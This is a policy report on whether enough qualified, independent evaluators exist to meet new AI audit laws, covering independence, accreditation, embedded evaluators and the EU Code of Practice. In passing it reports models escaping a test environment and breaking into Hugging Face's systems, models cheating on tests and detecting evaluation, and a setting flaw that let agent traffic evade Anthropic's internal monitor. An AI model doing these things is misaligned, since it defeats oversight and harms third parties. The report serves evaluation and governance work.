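# Whether there are enough qualified independent AI evaluators to meet new legal requirements

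## What independent AI evaluation is and how a law can require it

In an independent AI evaluation, people who do not work for an AI developer examine its models or the company itself. At first this was voluntary, and a few developers let a few research groups test their models under contracts that each pair negotiated privately. Governments are now starting to require it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators, and Illinois has enacted a law requiring annual audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. According to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, and their lawmakers are still learning the pitfalls.

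A statute may require a qualified, independent third party to assess a developer's next model, but much of the current wording on such assessments does not say who qualifies or who decides. The White House accord with leading AI companies, released on 29 September 2026, calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a stricter definition, but the accord is public and anyone can check the claim against it.

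### Evaluation, audit and certification

Writers in this field use their main terms loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-society group that works on technology and rights, uses "third-party assessment" to cover everything from product audits to government testing in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The term covers at least three jobs: external evaluation, compliance audit and product certification. Larkfield, an invented developer, may need all three. It has trained a large general-purpose model and published a frontier AI framework, which sets out its own rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. It also hopes to sell European hospitals a program, built on the model, that reads chest X-rays.

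An external evaluation examines the model. Larkfield claims that its model cannot help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and an evaluator tests that claim. A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes three ways to do this. The evaluator can rerun Larkfield's tests to see whether the results hold. It can review whether those tests measure the right thing, since a quiz about pathogens may mostly measure general knowledge of microbiology and not the ability to build a weapon. Or it can run its own tests, including attempts to break the safeguards as a criminal would. All of this takes knowledge of biology and skill in drawing out what a model can do. If the model produces a workable protocol, Larkfield's claim is false, but the evaluator learns less from failing to get one, because a better tester might have succeeded. The finding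 also applies only to the version tested.

The Forum lists one further use of outside experts, which is to supplement the developer's own testing team. These experts design tests for internal use and are seldom brought in to check the developer's claims. If a statute required only that developers involve external experts, Larkfield could comply this way.

A compliance audit examines the company. Larkfield's framework might promise that a safety committee will review all test results before a release, and that nobody can copy the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) without two approvals. The auditor reads the committee's minutes, samples the access logs and interviews staff, and need not prompt the model at all. The audit can establish whether Larkfield kept its promises, but not whether those promises were adequate. If the framework sets its danger threshold far too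 high, Larkfield can pass the audit even though its model is dangerous. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against, and adds that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria of sufficient detail.

Liability may narrow audits further. *Independent evaluations*, part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites one commenter's view that AI audits should stay close to a yes-or-no inquiry because auditors could be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are. Limiting audits in this way would reduce auditors' risk, but it would also favour whatever is easiest to check.

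Product certification checks a product with a defined purpose against fixed legal requirements. Larkfield's X-ray program cannot go on sale in the EU without a CE marking, which depends on a procedure called conformity assessment. According to the trade site ComplexDiscovery, some makers can carry out this procedure through their own internal controls, while others engage a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products before sale. The assessor needs to know product law and, in this case, medical devices. Unlike the other two reports, the certificate legally allows the product to be sold in the EU. It covers the X-ray program in its intended use and provides almost no evidence about whether the underlying model would help somebody attack a power grid.

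What any of these reports can establish also depends on how much the developer lets the assessor see. Brundage and colleagues, whose definition of "audit" includes testing the model, propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they regard as the most rigorous practice in early 2026, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, so even if Larkfield had been honest, it could not have bought an audit that ruled out deception.

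### The parts of independence

Definitions of an independent evaluator differ in how much separation from the company they require. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) treats an assessment as third-party if it comes from outside the team that built the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that sufficiently separate internal staff may carry out open-ended testing. Brundage and colleagues reject internal audit departments as too close to the company to give credible assurance. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, similarly says in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* that evaluators should be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

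Ownership is the easiest part to put in a contract, but the wording still matters. In September 2026 more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. One of its conditions is that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them. The association's technical standard, AEF-1, is narrower and rules out control only by the company under test. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this leaves room for control by a rival. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement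 because of it. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Income is harder to police. The letter excludes fees that depend on the findings, but an evaluator on a fixed fee can still depend on one client for most of its revenue. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small enough for this to be a real danger. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI has enough clients for such a limit to work.

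Individual evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. One question in AEF-1 is whether evaluation staff work for the tested company or its competitors at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman reports that in an assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the answer on the form was "No", which was correct as the question was worded. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months. Many experts in frontier AI hold shares in frontier companies, however, and Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. They would bar the lead auditor from having direct holdings in the audited company and require everyone else to disclose theirs.

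Independence also depends on who chooses the evaluator. Even an evaluator with no shares in the company and a guaranteed fee has a reason to please the company if it wants to be invited back. Safety claims about AI now rest on tests by the company itself or by vendors it has selected, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators instead.

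Influence over an evaluator's findings begins before the report is drafted, because whoever sets the scope determines which failures the evaluator can find. Desai adds the case of a firm that assesses controls it helped design. The letter calls for the evaluator to have full editorial control, while Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors, with its responses on the record.

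An evaluator may also control the content of its report but be unable to publish it. Under the letter's proposal, companies could redact reports only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and a summary to the public, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Under a contract with neither safeguard, Larkfield could commission a thorough evaluation and withhold an alarming result.

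### The parts of qualification

Competence also includes both subject expertise and skill in testing models. Subject expertise is knowledge of the harm in question, such as biology for biological weapons or offensive security for hacking. A virologist may have that knowledge but not know how to get the best performance out of a model, or how much a small change in wording can alter the result. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which sought experts to advise the AI Office on its requirements for evaluators, listed several kinds of relevant experience, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards), uplift studies (which measure how much better people perform a task with the model than without it), and white-box evaluations (which examine the model's internal workings).

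Evaluators need good information security before they get access, because they may handle an unreleased model with its safeguards reduced. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to show that they can protect such material before they receive it. An excellent university group with ordinary university computers may fail on this point alone. Evaluators also need audit method, which means defining a scope, gathering and sampling evidence, and documenting the reasoning so that someone else could repeat the work. Accountants and security assessors are highly skilled at this. Desai observes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each bring something necessary, but that neither background qualifies a person to assess every aspect of an AI system.

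Few people combine even two of these. The Forum says that experts with both testing skill and deep subject knowledge are scarce, and that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. The obvious remedy is a team, and Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. They concede that the lead could be in charge in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. Far fewer candidates will therefore qualify under a law that requires one organisation to have every skill than under a law that accepts a consortium.

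### Who vouches for the assessor

A developer's customers cannot judge any of this for themselves, and most legislators cannot either. The law can supply a voucher in several ways.

Under accreditation, a recognised body confirms that an assessor is competent and impartial for a defined task. A government or an international association usually backs that body. Under licensing, an assessor may not do the work at all without the state's permission. Several US bills would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess AI developers. Registration is entry in an official list. It is close to licensing if the registrar tests competence before admitting anyone. If the registrar only records names and addresses, a listing is not evidence of competence, though people may take it as such.

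Most of the system for accrediting and overseeing frontier AI evaluators has yet to be built. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that AI assurance was fragmented and largely ad hoc. The think tank interface wants the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators, and the Office has been developing a system to score their qualifications and independence. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation, with endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. They would also create an "auditor of auditors" that could inspect auditors' work and revoke their credentials. It would be modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

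An accreditation body needs a standard to test applicants against, but people in the field still disagree about what good work is. If the law makes a licence compulsory before anyone can earn one, no one can lawfully work as an assessor, however many people are capable of it. Registration without a test avoids this problem, but it gives no assurance that the people listed are competent, which was the reason for having a list.

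### Nominal and substantive compliance

Larkfield can obey the statute in two ways. The first is nominal compliance, in which the developer meets the wording of the duty through an assessment unlikely to detect a serious failure. For example, Larkfield hires a small firm, independent on paper, for ten days to rerun two of its published tests on the version of the model that customers already use, and the firm confirms the results in a short letter. The second is substantive compliance, which requires an assessment able to detect a serious failure and evaluators who are free to report it. In this case, evaluators with the relevant skills choose their own tests, work on the model that Larkfield is about to release, see the company's internal results, and may publish their conclusions even if they find the model dangerous. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes allow nominal compliance,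 letting organisations meet commitments "in form but not in substance".

A narrow scope can be legitimate. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a targeted check may suffice for a model far from any dangerous threshold, which is reasonable if someone other than the developer has confirmed that the model is far from one. CDT (2025) says specific assessments help motivate action, but warns against pursuing specificity at the expense of broader inquiry. For the particular model being assessed, the scope must be wide enough that the assessment could find the failure the law was meant to prevent. Readers can judge this only if the report states which version the assessor examined, what methods they used, what they left out and whether the company refused access.

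Even skilled evaluators acting in good faith may not produce reliable assessments. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, because it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend. CDT describes eight factors that effective third-party assessment needs, and warns that a badly designed regime could overlook the most consequential risks or protect companies more than people. It gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Miranda Bogen of CDT also argues, in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe.

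Whether compliance with a law is substantive or only nominal depends on who may assess a model, who checks the assessor, and what happens if no assessor can be found. Drafters can easily overlook the last of these, which may determine the other two. If the statute doesn't cover this case and Larkfield can't find a qualified assessor, it must hold back its model, call an inadequate firm qualified, or release the model without an assessment and argue that compliance was impossible. If the statute excuses developers who search and find nobody, a shortage of evaluators ends the duty, and Larkfield has little reason to search hard.

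## The organisations that evaluate frontier models today

Larkfield would have few outside evaluators to choose from today. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described a growing field that still consisted of a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. The private evaluators often concentrate on particular risks. They mostly test what models can do, for the few developers that volunteer, and have little experience of auditing a whole company.

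### Who tests for which risk

Developers name some of their outside testers in system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, used these documents and a survey of the companies to compare outside testing at eight developers in 2025. OpenAI's list was the longest, with nine organisations for GPT-5. The table sorts them by the risks they tested for. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

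| Risk | Private and non-profit testers of GPT-5 | Government testers of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | SecureBio (what the model can do); FAR.AI and Gray Swan (getting past its safeguards) | CAISI, UK AISI |
| Chemical weapons | None named | CAISI, UK AISI |
| Hacking | Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular | CAISI, UK AISI |
| Covert and deceptive behaviour | Apollo Research | None named |
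| Automating AI research, escaping human control and copying itself, sabotage | METR | None named |
| Psychosocial harms | Microsoft's AI Red Team | None named |

Biology has the most testers, but SecureBio was the only one outside government that measured the underlying danger. It tested the model's biological abilities with fixed question sets, longer agent tasks and manual attempts to draw out dangerous answers, while FAR.AI and Gray Swan tried to defeat the safeguards. The list includes no private tester for chemical weapons, and no tester of any kind specifically for nuclear or radiological weapons. METR was the only outside tester named for three risks, so OpenAI would have had no named alternative for any of them if METR had been too busy. Microsoft's team is also listed, although Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and would fail most proposed definitions of independence.

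The table would look different for another developer. Anthropic used both UK AISI and Apollo Research to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, or behaviour the developer did not intend, so that model had two outside testers for deception. Google DeepMind said it used civil-society and commercial organisations to test Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name them. xAI also reported outside tests without naming the testers. The Chinese developer Z.ai named a research academy under China's industry ministry. The Institute found no mention of outside evaluators for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Nobody outside Google or xAI can judge whether their testers were qualified, which matters if a law relies on the developer's word that they were.

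There is a separate gap in the evaluation of harms short of catastrophe. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports by developers and 248 outside evaluations, and also drew on interviews with developers. It found uneven coverage of bias, fairness, privacy, environmental impact and labour. Developers' own reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on environmental impact was declining. Laws limited to catastrophic risk would not close this gap.

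More evaluators have appeared in 2026. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, has worked with METR inside OpenAI. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, studies how models behave when tested. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the company's evaluators, and mentions early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

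The number of people an evaluator can put on one job is a better guide to supply than the number of organisations. The teams whose size is public are small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 assessment of Anthropic's internal monitoring that took one METR employee three weeks. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent system. The largest of these teams, at Anthropic that autumn, had about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

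Between 20 October and 5 November 2026, METR published four pieces of work on two competing companies: two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report, a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and the test of OpenAI's monitoring. If both companies needed an evaluator like METR in the same month, they would be competing for some of the same people.

### What 75 system cards disclose

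One study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tried to measure the whole field by matching every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers had run 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations internally. The remaining 32 per cent comes to about 166 evaluations, or a little over two per card.

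The researchers describe the visible layer of outside evaluators as thin. The same evaluators recur across developers, and in some cases a developer helps to fund an organisation that evaluates it. Much of the money comes from the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found this funding significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders were assigned to evaluators at random. They recommend more transparency, a wider base of funders and stronger institutions to connect the parts of the field.

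The method covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Nobody can look up the funders of a tester that Google hires but does not name. A count based on system cards also misses confidential work, as well as assessments that evaluators publish on their own websites, as METR does, unless a card cites them. The true share of outside work could therefore be higher than 32 per cent.

The share could also be lower if measured by effort instead of the number of entries. A count gives a quick run of a standard benchmark the same weight as three weeks of attacks by specialists. Developers also write the cards themselves, and according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI agrees excerpts with its evaluators but has the final say on what goes in. The 68 per cent is therefore best read as a measure of what developers publish about testing. A large hidden supply of evaluators still seems unlikely,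 because developers gain credibility by naming respected outsiders and most have little reason to conceal them.

### How evaluators depend on developers

The most obvious form of dependence is payment. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers for their time, and its own experts then rate the severity of the results and write the reports. Anthropic pays Accenture, but said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

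An evaluator that refuses fees still needs access to the developer's model. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units used to meter model use), which it used mostly to analyse data. This is a weaker tie than a fee, because the tokens are of little use except for doing the work, but they are still worth money, and an evaluator on a fixed budget could do less without them.

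Philanthropy has paid for much of the work that developers do not pay for. Tech Policy Press calls this support unpredictable and too small for a field that has to grow. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary, reports that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 removed about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. By its account, one organisation, Coefficient Giving, now recommends where roughly a third of the field's funding goes. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it under its earlier name of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. An evaluator can therefore take no money from a developer and still be connected to it through its main donor, although these connections do not show that Coefficient Giving has favoured Anthropic or pressured an evaluator.

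Personal ties between evaluators and AI companies are common because the field is small. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the rules for accountants applied. METR deserves some credit for disclosing this information.

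Staff can also leave an evaluator to work for a developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods, during which a former evaluator could not take certain jobs, and note that US law bars certain senior bank examiners for a year from paid work for banks they have supervised. Their main concern, however, is that evaluators might carry secrets to a developer's competitors. A ban on joining competitors would address that concern, but it would not deter an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of a job at the company under assessment. That would require a ban on joining the company itself. Either ban would make evaluation a less attractive career, which is a drawback when there are so few evaluators.

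Evaluators may depend on AI companies most for access to models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on their "good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). He attributes short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this. Publication terms add to the pressure. For GPT-5, evaluators could publish tests of the released model without asking OpenAI, but needed its approval to publish what they had learned before release. They were therefore less free to disclose an alarming finding if they made it early enough to prevent the release. A legal right of access would remove much of this dependence, which more money alone would not do.

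### Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. This was the first of three proposed steps towards slowing AI development, and Amodei described it as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step whether or not other companies followed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial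 control.

METR's test in March is the best evidence for embedding evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic runs monitors that watch the AI agents working inside the company. METR's employee found that changing a single software setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, making it much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing the model over the internet would have had almost no chance of finding it, because the fault was not in the model. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators on site can interview staff, follow up surprises and notice when documents do not match practice. For an earlier review in 2025, METR had worked from internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

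Access of this kind doesn't guarantee a thorough investigation. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also too large for the team, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

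The main objection is that evaluators who work among a company's staff will come to see things as the staff do. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless with nobody to explain them. He is right on both points, but they conflict, because the conversations that inform an embedded evaluator could also make the evaluator sympathetic to the company.

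Gyges also objects that the evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared his proposal to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges writes that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke, and too few staff to be a serious check on it. Rotating evaluators might reduce the risk of capture but would not give them any authority. Amodei has since moved closer to Gyges's position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI.

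### What the evaluators may publish

Under the terms Amodei announced in September, Anthropic may redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but may not redact a finding because it is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves any right to redact has already failed on safety. Edwards expected politics and commerce to determine what gets redacted.

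Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, has more precise terms. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, sets out the terms. Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly describe the redactions and state whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

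The first large test came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

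This episode offers evidence for both sides of the argument. Anthropic did not suppress the conclusions, and METR used its right to tell readers how much was missing. But the redactions were made at least partly for commercial reasons, as Edwards had predicted, even if slowing competitors may also be good for safety. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning and must trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is independent.

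METR's conduct offers some evidence that it is independent. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator could easily have left that out. However, the disagreement concerned a warning level, and METR has not yet had to publish a finding that would prevent a major Anthropic release.

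Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. Few non-profits could hire on that scale, and Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client. But it makes money by helping companies and governments deploy AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the technology. Anthropic admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

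### Whether evaluators can keep up

Some evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they had only days to study a model before its release, where they once had weeks. For the 2025 models in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the longest access any evaluator had was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. Those figures come from the companies and describe the best case, so they do not prove a decline, but they give an idea of how much time evaluators have lost if their accounts are right. Several evaluators often share one connection to the model, with a usage cap, and reach it before they can finish a large evaluation.

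Tests are also getting more expensive. Models now score so highly on routine hacking benchmarks that the scores no longer distinguish them, and harder tests use far more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws in software. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. He says the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. One frontier developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. A philanthropic grant that covers salaries may not cover many tests of this kind.

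Chan said that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when they thought the person worked at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Steinhardt told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem. It could affect embedded evaluators in particular, since a model may mistake someone working from a company laptop for an employee.

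Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues for testing during training, because a capable misaligned model could do harm inside the company before any release. If he is right, a few weeks of testing before each launch is not enough, and evaluators will need to be present for most of the year. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They acknowledge that this may take evaluators' staff away from pre-release testing and research, though they expect demand to increase the supply over time. Chiodo sets an even more demanding standard. He wants an audit team to include every role on the development team, since auditors can't examine work that none of them knows how to do.

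The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that few organisations can do this work, but it dates from August 2025, before most of these demands arose. The Forum's members are the developers, who have an interest in this conclusion because scarcity gives them an excuse for using no outsiders. It also supports the Forum's view that outside assessment should complement internal work and happen "where appropriate". Developers are also partly responsible for the shortage, because they decide how many outsiders get access and so how many can gain experience.

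Brundage and colleagues reached a similar view, although they want far more outside scrutiny than the Forum does. Charnock and colleagues repeat this view, but they cite Brundage and colleagues for it, so they add little independent support. The mapping of system cards is better corroboration because it counts evaluations instead of relying on opinion. It found the same small group of outside evaluators appearing repeatedly.

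In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the main obstacle is the lack of a system that requires and rewards the use of expertise, rather than a shortage of talent. They say that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, leading cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of the relevant expertise, and they support a bill in Congress that would create such a system. They also write that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. These claims can both be true, since a law could draw people out of the developers and turn cybersecurity specialists into evaluators. But that would take time, and a duty that begins next year has to rely largely on people who already work outside those companies.

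## The EU Code of Practice's call for outside evaluators

Developers that adopt the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already commit to having qualified outsiders test their most capable models before release. The commitment has two exceptions, one of which covers a developer that looks for an evaluator but does not appoint one.

### From the AI Act to the code

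The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not itself require outside evaluators.

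The code offers one way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, which the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed as adequate. Signing reduces a company's administrative burden and gives it more legal certainty. However, the chapter drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show compliance by other means. Such a company will have made no specific promise about outside evaluators.

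The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either. Companies without a systemic-risk model can also sign, so the number of signatories does not show how many developers need an evaluator.

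In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. They also warned that the computing threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria or give providers a quick way to contest the classification. If the Commission does none of these, the duties will fall on many more companies than the drafters assumed, and they will all draw on the same few evaluators.

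Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

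### What Appendix 3.5 requires

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. Every signatory must consider at least four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Qualified evaluators may be hardest to find for manipulation. None of the nine organisations that OpenAI named for GPT-5 tested for it, though Microsoft's work on psychosocial harms came closest.

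One round of new models from 5 to 15 providers would therefore call for 20 to 60 risk-specific evaluations, though one evaluator could cover several risks. A developer must also update the risk assessment for its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed. It may reuse earlier work that still applies.

To be adequately qualified, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, along with skill and experience in evaluating models. It must also have suitable information security and, if it needs access to commercial secrets, must have agreed to protect them. Appendix 3.4 gives some signs of expertise for evaluation teams in general: a relevant PhD or recognised publications, a published and respected test of the team's own design, or three years of relevant work. A new doctorate in virology would count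 towards knowledge of the subject, but not towards skill or experience in evaluating models.

No one certifies evaluators under the code, so each signatory decides for itself whether an evaluator qualifies and explains the choice in its Model Report, the account of a model's risks that it sends to the AI Office. The appendix sets no minimum number of evaluators or tests, so a signatory could hire one team for each risk and have it use a single method. However, other parts of the code require evaluations to be rigorous and reproducible, and to use state-of-the-art techniques to draw out what the model can do.

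### Access, information and time

Evaluators who test before release are entitled to adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this access covers the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks and methods. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission. It must make sure the evaluators have adequate staff, but may rely on their own assurance, which is a weak check on a small organisation that has taken on too much work.

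A separate provision, Measure 3.5, covers the period after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and may not normally delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. This limit does not apply to evaluators who test before release, who control publication subject to any confidentiality terms they have already accepted.

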